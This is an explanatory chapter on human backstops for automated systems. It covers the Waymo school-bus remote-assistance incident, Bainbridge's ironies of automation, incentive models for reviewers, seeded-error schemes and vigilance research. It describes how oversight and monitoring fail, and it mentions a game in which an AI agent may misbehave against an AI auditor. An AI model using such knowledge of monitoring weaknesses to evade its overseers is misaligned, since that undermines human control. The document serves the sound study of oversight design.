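# Human-Machine Handoffs and the Limits of Human Backstops

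## What handoffs and human backstops are, and why they are hard

Many automated systems rely on a person to take over, approve or correct when the machine reaches its limits. For example, on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside stopped for a school bus on the other side of a road in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.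 The report does not explain why the agent answered "No".

A *handoff* is the transfer of a decision or of control from a machine to a person, or back, with the information and time that go with it. In Austin the car handed over a single question and kept control of the driving. The *operator* is the individual who watches, checks or takes over from the machine, here the agent in Michigan. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the system and employs or instructs the operator, here Waymo. (Everyday usage often calls the company the operator, which hides the difference between the two.)

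A *human backstop* is a person assigned to catch the failures of an automated system. Its value depends on the *error rate*, the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong before any human check, and on the *catch rate*, the share of those errors that the operator detects and corrects. If a machine errs in 2 per cent of cases and the operator catches half of the errors, 1 per cent of cases still go wrong. The operator can also introduce errors, either by giving bad advice or through a mistaken *override*, which is a decision to replace or reject the machine's output. The car in Austin had stopped, as Texas law requires, before the agent's mistaken answer sent it forward.

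### Five forms of handoff

Handoffs differ in who starts them, how long the operator has and what the operator sees.

| Form | Who starts it | Time the operator has | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Usually the machine, with an alarm | Seconds | The live situation, often after a spell of attending to something else |
| Approval gate | The machine, before it acts | No deadline, but often many requests | The proposed action |
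| Referral of hard cases | The machine, when its confidence is low | Whatever the queue allows | The case, sometimes with a shortlist of answers |
| Remote assistance | The machine, with a question | Usually seconds | The question and a distant view of the scene |
| Review after the fact | The person affected, or an auditor | Days or longer | The finished decision and its record |

In a takeover, the operator must resume direct control within a limited time. Good Morning America reported that Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives the car on highways while the driver does something else, gives the driver ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. Mercedes-Benz says the prompts become more urgent during that time. If the driver still does not respond, the car brakes to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Stopping is safer than continuing without a response, but a stationary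 car on a highway is also a hazard, so the driver's response still matters.

At an approval gate, the machine waits for a person's consent before it acts, and the difficulty is the number of requests. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97 per cent of the prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the tool proposed. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97 per cent alone is little guide to how often users catch harmful ones. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the prompts with an automated check as the default for most subscribers. The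 tool goes back to asking the user once the check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

In some handoffs, the machine handles routine cases alone and refers hard ones to a person. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set has one member, the machine acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, which makes the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. The weakness of this method is that no person sees the machine's confident errors. A 95 per cent guarantee allows up to one set in twenty to lack the right answer, and the machine acts alone on any of those sets that has a single member.

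In remote assistance the machine keeps control and asks for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching any car continuously, and that a car's software may use or reject the answer. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies his staff asked refused to say how often their agents intervene. The companies gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin followed it. In November 2026, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported a new federal inquiry into whether an earlier software fix had corrected how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Waymo replied that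 it had received no citations since March.

Review after the fact includes appeals to a human reviewer and audits of past decisions. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes it from control, meaning measures taken before or during operation to prevent a failure. The reviewer has time and a full record, but review helps the person affected only if someone can detect the error and undo it. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it discovers the fraud soon enough, but after a collision, a review can only inform later decisions.

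*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lays out a coarser scheme that much writing on AI uses. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. An approval gate puts the operator in the loop. Remote assistance fits the scheme badly, since a Waymo agent answers one question and monitors nothing before or after it. The labels also leave out how much time and information the operator gets.

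### Bainbridge's argument

The standard account of why people struggle in these roles comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. These are mainly monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone who can.

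Taking over requires skills that automation has stopped the operator from using. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often and learn mainly from seeing the results of their own actions. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

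The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this and must act on minimal information. The alarm probably means that something unusual has happened, so responding takes more skill than average.

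Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder in one respect, though it looks easier. Citing experiments on vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, but it is unclear who would notice if an alarm failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions step by step in real time, because the deployer installed it to make decisions faster and use more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, with the same judgement the deployer thought inadequate for the job.

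The argument applies most strongly to reliable machines, because operators who see an alarm once in years get none of the practice that several alarms a day would give them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may therefore need the greatest spending on training. She proposed a period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible, though she conceded that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She argued that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

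Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own, so her paper describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how large its effect is. Writers on AI safety have since applied her argument to systems that keep a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood cite it when they warn that a person who merely approves a computed decision can make an effectively automated process look supervised.

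### Four conditions for effective oversight

Bainbridge describes operators who want to do the job but cannot. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, set out a wider list of requirements. They argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. An operator can fail any one of these while meeting the other three.

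- **Causal power**: the operator can make a difference to the system or its effects. A factory worker sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague and hits the stop button at once, but the button is broken.
- **Epistemic access**: the operator knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when. An admissions officer may overrule a ranking of applicants and is keen to correct mistakes, but sees only the ranking, with no sign that the software misread a transcript.
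- **Self-control**: the operator can decide on a course of action and carry it through. A night-shift supervisor sees the warning, knows the right response and wants to make it, but freezes.
- **Fitting intentions**: the operator wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects. A reviewer spots a wrong output and could correct it in a moment, but lets it stand because every override means writing a report.

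The conditions often fail together. Sterz and colleagues illustrate lost self-control with the supervisor of a driverless fleet, whose work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A supervisor whose mind has wandered soon loses track of the situation too. Epistemic access also has parts that can fail separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, and distinguishes whether a sign of trouble is available in time from whether the person notices it. For example, a warning on a crowded screen is available but easy to miss.

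The framework is a conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, since a factory robot and an admissions tool demand different amounts. They require causal power, epistemic access and self-control for moral responsibility, so an operator who lacks any one of these is not morally responsible for a failure. That operator may still be blamed for it, a position Madeleine Elish named the *moral crumple zone*.

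### Inability and unwillingness

Operators are able to intervene when they can change the outcome, understand the situation and have self-control, but they also need the right intentions to be willing to do so. A working stop button, a clearer display or a shorter shift will help an operator who could not catch an error, but will do little for one who saw it and had a reason to leave it alone. Addressing that reason means changing pay, targets and the consequences operators face for overriding the system. Deployers can seldom tell from a decision log which problem they have, because it records the same click on "approve" in both cases.

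*Vigilance decrement*, the decline in detection as a person watches for rare events over time, counts as an inability. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention to other work. They allow that the carelessness people learn this way could count as a failure of self-control or as a drift in intentions.

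Willingness also has to be judged separately for the operator and the deployer. Either has *misaligned interests* when letting an error pass is better for them than catching it, but worse for those the system serves or affects. The reviewer who avoids writing reports has such an interest, and the employer may not know about it. Sterz and colleagues give another case, a personnel manager who must both check a hiring tool for unfairness and invite only the strongest candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties the employer gave the manager conflict.

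Suppose instead that the operator is conscientious but the deployer profits from the errors, as an insurer might when its software wrongly rejects claims. The deployer decides how many cases each operator reviews, what the screen shows and whether an override takes effect. It can give operators only thirty seconds a case without ever asking them to approve anything improper. The operators are then unable to catch the errors because the deployer is unwilling to let them, and training them will not fix this.

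A deployer can leave its operators unable to do their job without any such motive. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from an agent, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog, with delayed responses adding to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. Waymo had set the confirmation rule out of caution when it had fewer cars, and had not yet adapted it to the size of the fleet. The agents could not have cleared the backlog by trying harder, but the company gained nothing from the delays and had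 to suspend its service in the area.

The law addresses people's ability to oversee a system more readily than their willingness to do so. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers to make high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, which includes being able to understand the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Sterz and colleagues found little in the text about fitting intentions, apart from the pressure of the Act's penalties. Manheim and Homewood count aligned incentives among the requirements for human control, and they add that firms have reasons to hide their failures, or at least not to look hard for them.

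## Models of a reviewer's incentive to check

Economists model the willingness to check as a comparison of costs and benefits. A check takes time and attention, and it brings a benefit only when the machine has made an error and the operator finds it. Checking therefore pays when

error rate × catch rate × loss from an escaped error > cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs £3 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and an escaped error costs the deployer £5,000 in refunds and lost business. The deployer wants checks whenever the error rate is above 3 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.075 per cent. Suppose also that the operator bears the £3 as effort and loses only £50 when an error escapes, perhaps through a smaller bonus. The operator then wants to check only when the error rate is above 7.5 per cent. If the machine errs in 1 per cent of cases, a check saves the deployer £40 on average but saves the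 operator only 40p, so the operator will skip it.

The deployer's own threshold can also be too high. If each escaped error costs customers an extra £20,000 that the deployer doesn't pay, checks are worth their cost to everyone combined when the error rate is above 0.015 per cent, but the deployer wants them only when it is above 0.075 per cent. An insurer that profits from wrongly rejected claims would not want to pay for checks at any error rate.

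Operators also decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a task in which an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to sort out if it escapes. Checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.85 per cent. Above that rate, the worker checks for just long enough to bring escaped errors down to 0.85 per cent of cases, so a more accurate machine makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the share of errors that escape. Lijo's worker counts the full ten hours, even when somebody else has to spend them. A worker who counted only one of those hours would stop checking at 10 per cent, and would therefore let through every error from a machine that errs in 5 per cent of cases.

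A deployer that wants to stop checking has to know that the error rate is low enough, and it can only learn this by checking. Lijo calculates that a deployer must audit 352 drafts without finding an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a machine errs less than 0.85 per cent of the time. By the same formula, the deployer with a threshold of 0.075 per cent would need about 4,000.

Under such a rule, two operators with nearly equal skill may behave very differently. In the £3 example, with an error rate of 7.5 per cent, an operator who catches 81 per cent of errors gains by checking every case, while one who catches 79 per cent gains by checking none. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a rational worker who chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to verify the output. In that model, arbitrarily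 small differences in the ability to verify can produce sharply different behaviour. A deployer that sees one reviewer check carefully and another approve everything therefore can't conclude that the second is lazier by nature.

### Who should have the final say

The break-even rule takes the operator's role as given. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) asked whether the person or the machine should have authority over the final decision when the operator's effort depends on who has that authority.

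In this model, a decision has several options, and most are bad enough that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly. One option is the deployer's favourite, worth B to the deployer and βb to the operator. Another is the operator's favourite, worth αB to the deployer and b to the operator. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the two sides agree. The operator learns what the options are worth with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. The machine learns this with probability E, without effort, and then recommends the deployer's favourite.

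An operator with the final say picks their own favourite when they know the options, and otherwise follows the machine's recommendation if there is one. When the machine has the final say, the operator's knowledge matters only if the machine has found nothing. The payoffs are:

| | Deployer's payoff | Operator's payoff, before the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb |
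| Machine decides | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb |

The operator's marginal benefit from effort e is (1 − Eβ)b when the operator decides and (1 − E)b when the machine does. Both fall as E rises, so a better machine reduces effort under either arrangement. The operator also never works harder when the machine decides than when the operator does, because the machine often makes the operator's work irrelevant. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel", and a later section describes an experiment that looked for it among recruiters. Operators who make the final decision also reduce their effort as the machine improves, especially if they like its choices almost as much as their own.

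For a worked example, let B and b equal 1, let effort cost e²/2, and set E to 0.6 and β to 0.5. The operator then chooses an effort of 0.7 with the final say and 0.4 without it. The deployer receives:

| | Operator decides | Machine decides | No machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests fairly close (α = 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.728 | 0.8 |
| Interests further apart (α = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

If the operator worked equally hard either way, the deployer would never lose by letting the machine decide, since the machine picks the deployer's favourite whenever both know the options. In this model, human authority can benefit the deployer only because it makes the operator work harder. That extra effort is worth slightly more than the choices the deployer gives up when α = 0.8, the same when α is about 0.78, and much less when α = 0.5.

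In the last column, with α at 0.8, the deployer does best with no machine at all, because an operator with nothing to fall back on makes full effort. Adding a machine would help only if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time. The quadratic cost of effort exaggerates this result by allowing an unaided operator to learn the options with certainty. But even without that assumption, a deployer may prefer a machine that is less reliable than the best available when effort responds strongly to the machine's quality. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which the deployer biases towards options the operator dislikes so that the operator works harder to avoid them. Bainbridge's objection that deliberate unreliability leads to a loss of trust doesn't arise in the model, because operators know exactly how reliable the machine is.

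The basic model fits the referral of hard cases better than a human backstop, because in the model the machine gives either the correct answer or none. A backstop is meant to catch wrong answers that the machine gives with high confidence.

### The contracting paradox

A deployer could leave the machine as it is and pay the operator more to check. In the £3 example, the operator needs a personal stake of £375 per error to make checking worthwhile when the error rate is 1 per cent, £3,750 when it is 0.1 per cent, and £37,500 when it is 0.01 per cent.

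In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they called the human-AI contracting paradox. As the AI improves, the person checking it is less likely to find an error, so the firm must pay more to keep them checking. Even when a person and an AI together would give the best results, a rational firm might limit or delay its use of the AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

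Bastani and Cachon also argue that a machine with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee than a uniformly reliable one, and the break-even rule shows why. Suppose a machine errs in 1 per cent of cases and nobody can tell which. The operator with the 7.5 per cent threshold checks nothing. If all the errors instead fall in a recognisable tenth of the cases, the error rate there is 10 per cent, so the same operator will check that tenth without extra pay and catch 80 per cent of the errors. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a "third skill", beyond reviewing its output and fixing it. He adds that making inspection quicker or easier helps. Under the break-even rule, halving the cost of a check halves the error rate at which the operator starts checking.

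Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise favour automating the cases in which the AI is confident and sending the uncertain ones to people. They found that people make less effort when they see a confident prediction. Like any policy that sends people only the hard cases, this leaves the machine's confident errors unchecked.

### Two impossibility theorems

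In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) asked whether a better pay scheme could avoid the paradox. In their model, the machine errs with probability p. The operator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and more effort raises the catch rate. The deployer sees only whether the final outputs are correct, not the operator's effort, and pay can't be negative.

Their first theorem covers a risk-neutral operator whose pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs. To sustain any given level of effort, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, because effort changes the result only when the machine has made an error. If the error rate p is 0.1 per cent, the operator's diligence makes no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the reward for the remaining case has to justify the effort spent on all of them. But the deployer can't tell a corrected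 output from one that was right to begin with, so it must pay that reward for every correct output.

In the simplest version, an effort of e catches a share e of the errors and costs the operator e²/2. The operator raises e until it equals the error rate p times the reward for each correct output, so that reward has to be e/p. An effort of 0.8 costs the operator 0.32 units, and to induce it the deployer must offer 8 units per correct output when the error rate is 10 per cent and 800 when it is 0.1 per cent. If the 0.32 units equal the cost of the £3 check in the earlier example, 800 units come to £7,500 per correct output, which is more than the £5,000 that an escaped error costs the deployer.

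Paying the reviewer only for a random sample of outputs does not lower the deployer's expected payment. If the deployer verifies one output in ten, it has to multiply the reward by ten to keep the reviewer's incentive the same.

Their second theorem covers any rule under which pay depends on which outputs turn out to be correct and never falls when more of them are, such as a bonus for a perfect batch or pay for agreeing with other reviewers. Expected pay must still grow without limit as the error rate p falls, but the guaranteed growth is slower, at the rate of the logarithm of 1/p when the operator is indifferent to risk. The proof uses the fact that effort affects pay only through the accuracy of the final output. When the machine errs in a tenth of cases, the operator can move accuracy anywhere between 90 and 100 per cent. When it errs in a thousandth, the range is only 99.9 to 100 per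 cent. Checking takes the same effort in both cases, so pay has to rise by a similar amount across the narrow range as across the wide one, and the schedule gets steeper as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Each tenfold fall in the error rate adds the same amount to total pay, so the total grows logarithmically.

This proof requires a single pay schedule to sustain effort at every error rate. A deployer that knows its machine's error rate and can choose the batch size can pay less. In the example with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it could offer one bonus of 977 for a batch of 1,000 correct outputs. The operator would again choose an effort of 0.8, and the deployer would pay about 0.8 per case instead of 800. But the deployer would have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, which is much of the work it hired the operator to do. An operator who makes an effort of 0.8 would still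 lose the whole bonus on almost a fifth of the batches. The batches would also have to grow as the machine improves, to 10,000 cases at an error rate of 0.01 per cent. So the theorem does not rule out every scheme based on accuracy, but the ones that remain are hard to run.

### How seeded errors restore the incentive

Yin and colleagues propose that the deployer plant known errors in a small share of cases, called sentinel tasks, and pay the operator a bonus for each *seeded error* corrected, rather than for ordinary accuracy. Because the operator can't tell these cases from the rest, they have to decide how much effort to put into each case before knowing whether it contains a seeded error.

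Seeding differs from an ordinary spot check because the machine's answer in a seeded case is always wrong, so only an operator who looks will pass. In an ordinary spot check the answer is usually right, and an operator who approves everything nearly always passes. With seeding, the reward for effort depends on how often the deployer plants errors rather than how often the machine makes them. With the same costs as before, effort equals the seeding rate times the bonus. Seeding 5 per cent of the cases with a bonus of 16 gives an effort of 0.8.

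| Machine's error rate | Reward needed per correct output | Expected pay per case under that reward | Expected bonus per case with seeded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7.84 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.84 | 0.64 |

The deployer can seed fewer cases if it pays a larger bonus for each. Seeding 1 per cent of cases and paying a bonus of 80 produces the same effort at the same expected cost, provided the operator doesn't mind the added risk.

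A bonus that restores the operator's incentive to check can cost the deployer more than the checks save. The expected bonus of 0.64 is £6 a case. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the checks save only £4 a case, so the deployer loses money. The scheme breaks even at an error rate of 0.15 per cent, twice the deployer's original threshold. The operator receives £6 for £3 of effort, and if the deployer can cut basic pay by the £3 difference, the threshold returns to 0.075 per cent.

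Deployers also have to keep seeded errors from doing harm. An operator who catches 80 per cent of them misses 1 case in every 100 overall, which is ten times the number of real errors when the machine errs in 0.1 per cent of cases. A deployer that labels data can delete the seeded cases afterwards. It is much harder to see how to plant a realistic error in a car at speed, because the error would itself be dangerous.

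The idea is older than AI review. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) sets out the general theory with a story in which Ann, a restaurant owner, hires Bob to check the till against the bills each night. If Ann pays Bob for reporting a mismatch, he'll report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to look. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Rahman points to many real versions, including mystery shoppers and the covert tests of airport screeners covered in a later section.

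Ann's contract withholds pay for false alarms, which addresses a problem that Yin and colleagues' model leaves out. Their operator earns the bonus by supplying the right answer, but at many approval gates the operator only accepts or rejects, so a bonus for rejecting seeded errors would go to anyone who rejected everything. However, if real errors also occur, Ann's contract denies Bob his wage when he reports a genuine mismatch on a night when she took nothing. A deployer that copied the contract would need to investigate rejected cases before deciding whether to pay, or it would withhold pay from operators who caught real errors.

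Seeding works only if operators cannot recognise the seeded cases. Yin and colleagues discuss two ways of making these cases. The deployer can alter the machine's output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors that look artificial. Or it can reuse the machine's own past mistakes, which look natural but run out. They are scarcest when the machine is very reliable, which is also when seeding is most useful.

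Recognising some of the seeded cases weakens an operator's incentive to check but does not remove it. Effort depends on how likely the operator thinks it is that an ordinary-looking case has been seeded. If operators put this at 4 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent, effort in the example drops from 0.8 to 0.64. If they can pick out every seeded case before making any effort, they will check only those cases, and the deployer will see excellent scores while real errors go through. Rahman notes that the same failure can happen more quickly if someone who knows which cases are tests tells the person being tested.

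### What large fines would do

Both impossibility theorems assume that pay can't fall below zero, and the result changes completely without that assumption. If the deployer of the machine that errs in 0.1 per cent of cases fines the operator £7,500 for each error that escapes, the operator again chooses an effort of 0.8. Errors now escape in only 1 case in 5,000, so the expected fine is £1.50 a case. A basic wage of £4.50 a case covers the expected fine and the £3 cost of effort. The deployer's net cost stays at £3 a case however rare errors become, as long as it raises the fine to match.

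Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime uses the same trade-off, in which a severe punishment makes up for a low chance of being caught. But few employers could collect such a fine. The operator earns £22,500 between escaped errors and would lose a third of that each time, despite making the effort the deployer wanted. If the deployer could fine the operator at most £450, the pay for 100 cases, the operator would catch only about 5 per cent of errors.

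Fines can also lead an operator to reject everything. If the operator is fined for missed errors but not for mistaken overrides, rejecting everything avoids every fine and takes no effort. The deployer then has to penalise needless rejections too, which requires identifying them.

The fine also works only if somebody keeps looking for escaped errors. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game between an agent that may misbehave and an auditor that decides how often to inspect it. Both are AI systems, but the reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement. At equilibrium, if the gap between the reward for good behaviour and the penalty for bad behaviour grows tenfold, the auditor inspects a tenth as often. The rate of misbehaviour does not change, because it depends only on what the auditor gains and loses by inspecting. For human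 operators, this means a heavier fine may simply lead supervisors to check less. A deployer can avoid this by committing to a fixed rate of audits, for example by seeding errors at a fixed rate.

A regulator that used fines to raise the deployer's loss from £5,000 to £50,000 per error would lower the deployer's threshold to 0.0075 per cent, but the operator's threshold would stay at 7.5 per cent until the deployer changed the operator's job.

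If deployers can neither fine operators heavily nor afford large rewards, they may stop asking for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who always succeeds when careful and often succeeds when careless. Pay can't be negative, so the lowest wage that makes care worthwhile is the extra cost of being careful divided by the chance that careless work fails. If care costs £3 more and careless work succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the wage must be at least £300. The firm may prefer to offer what they call a "bad job", with low pay and low effort, even when careful work would create more value in total. They argue that AI pushes firms in this direction because it makes acceptable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. In a human backstop's version of the bad job, the operator clicks "approve" and the deployer expects nothing more.

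### Operators who misjudge the machine

The models so far assume that operators know the error rate and respond to it rationally. The rate is hard to learn when errors are rare. If a machine errs in 0.1 per cent of cases, an operator who checks 500 cases and catches 80 per cent of errors has about a two-in-three chance of finding none. That operator could easily conclude that the machine never fails, and if they then stop checking, they will get no evidence to the contrary.

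Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model the effects of such mistakes on a worker who has limited time and decides how much to spend on each project. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint output, because the worker can safely move on to more projects. If the worker overestimates the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint output worse. If the worker underestimates the AI, joint output still improves as the AI gets better, but more slowly. Correcting the worker's beliefs is enough to remove the paradox because the worker wants as much successful output as possible. Athey and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about accurate beliefs because their operator wants something different from the deployer. Correcting beliefs would not help in the case of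 the operator with £50 at stake, who already judges the machine correctly.

Lijo also finds that trusting the machine too much is worse than trusting it too little. A worker who believes it errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes a task at first, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who believes it errs ten times more often than it does wastes only about 7 minutes. These figures assume an error rate high enough for both workers to do some checking. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, using business briefs with nine figures each to check. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. When it had accurate rates, the point at which it switched between checking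 everything and checking nothing was close to the break-even point. This is good evidence that a reviewer who follows the rule will behave as the model predicts, but it doesn't show that people follow the rule.

Seeding errors works fairly well even if reviewers respond to the bonus less than the model expects. Yin and colleagues simulated reviewers who made only 25 to 75 per cent of the predicted effort, and the scheme still gave more precise statistical estimates for the same budget than methods that ignore incentives. Simulations can't show how people would feel about being tested, or whether they would respond at all. A later section covers experiments that changed reviewers' pay, which give more direct evidence.

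### Professional conscience

The operator in these models cares only about money and effort. Many real operators would also be ashamed to let a serious error through, and how much this changes their incentive to check depends on what exactly they care about.

Suppose an operator minds an escaped error as much as losing £500 of their own money. Added to the £50 they already stand to lose, this lowers their threshold from 7.5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. But this motive, like a cash reward, depends on an event that becomes rarer as the machine improves, so at an error rate of 0.1 per cent even this conscientious operator stops checking. In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative similarly claims that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

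Other operators care about doing the job properly, whether or not they find anything. A pharmacist may read every label because they consider it part of the job. For them, the check costs less than £3, and perhaps nothing, since skipping it would be unpleasant in itself. If the cost is zero, the break-even rule is met at any error rate above zero and the paradox disappears. When the machine is very reliable, this kind of conscience helps a deployer more than any amount of concern about the consequences of an error. However, it does nothing to prevent vigilance decrement.

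## Laboratory experiments on monitoring a machine and taking over from it

People can miss errors even when they are trying to catch them, as when a pharmacist carefully reads every label but overlooks a wrong one. To find out how often this happens, psychologists have asked volunteers to watch a machine or take over from it. The volunteers have no quota to meet, don't risk their careers by raising an alarm, and hurt nobody when they miss something. The results are therefore evidence about people's ability to act as a backstop, but they can't show how an employee would behave when approving is quicker or better paid than checking.

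### Watching a reliable machine

In 1948 Norman Mackworth had British military personnel watch a clock-like device whose hand moved in single steps, and report its occasional double steps. They typically detected fewer as time went on, and responded more slowly. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Shorter spells of work, breaks and feedback all helped, and amphetamines helped for a short time. Competing work can't explain the decline, because the watchers had nothing else to do.

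Most operators have other work besides monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

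After about 20 minutes, the people working with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, but it could also be a sensible use of limited attention, since people had to look away from the tracking task to check the automated routine. People who only monitored did well, but this doesn't contradict Mackworth's findings, because each session ended at about the point where Bainbridge expected watchers to start failing. The main contrast was between steady and changing reliability, rather than between good and bad automation. Operators may therefore become less watchful when a machine is predictable, even if it is not especially accurate.

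### Searching for rare targets

Errors are much rarer in many working systems than in these simulations, and rarity itself makes people miss things. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags that held a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations. People may become less able to tell targets from other items, a loss of *sensitivity*, or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, a shift in *criterion*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test these explanations. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity changed by 0.13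 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero.

A shift of this kind can be rational. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average strength of evidence from targets and that from other items. A searcher with a d′ of 2 and a threshold halfway between the two averages misses 16 per cent of targets and raises false alarms on 16 per cent of other items. If half the items are targets, no other threshold gives fewer mistakes. The table shows the results for 1,000 items when only 20 are targets.

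| Searcher's threshold | Targets missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, as before | 3 | 156 | 159 |
| The one that minimises total mistakes | 17 | 2 | 18 |

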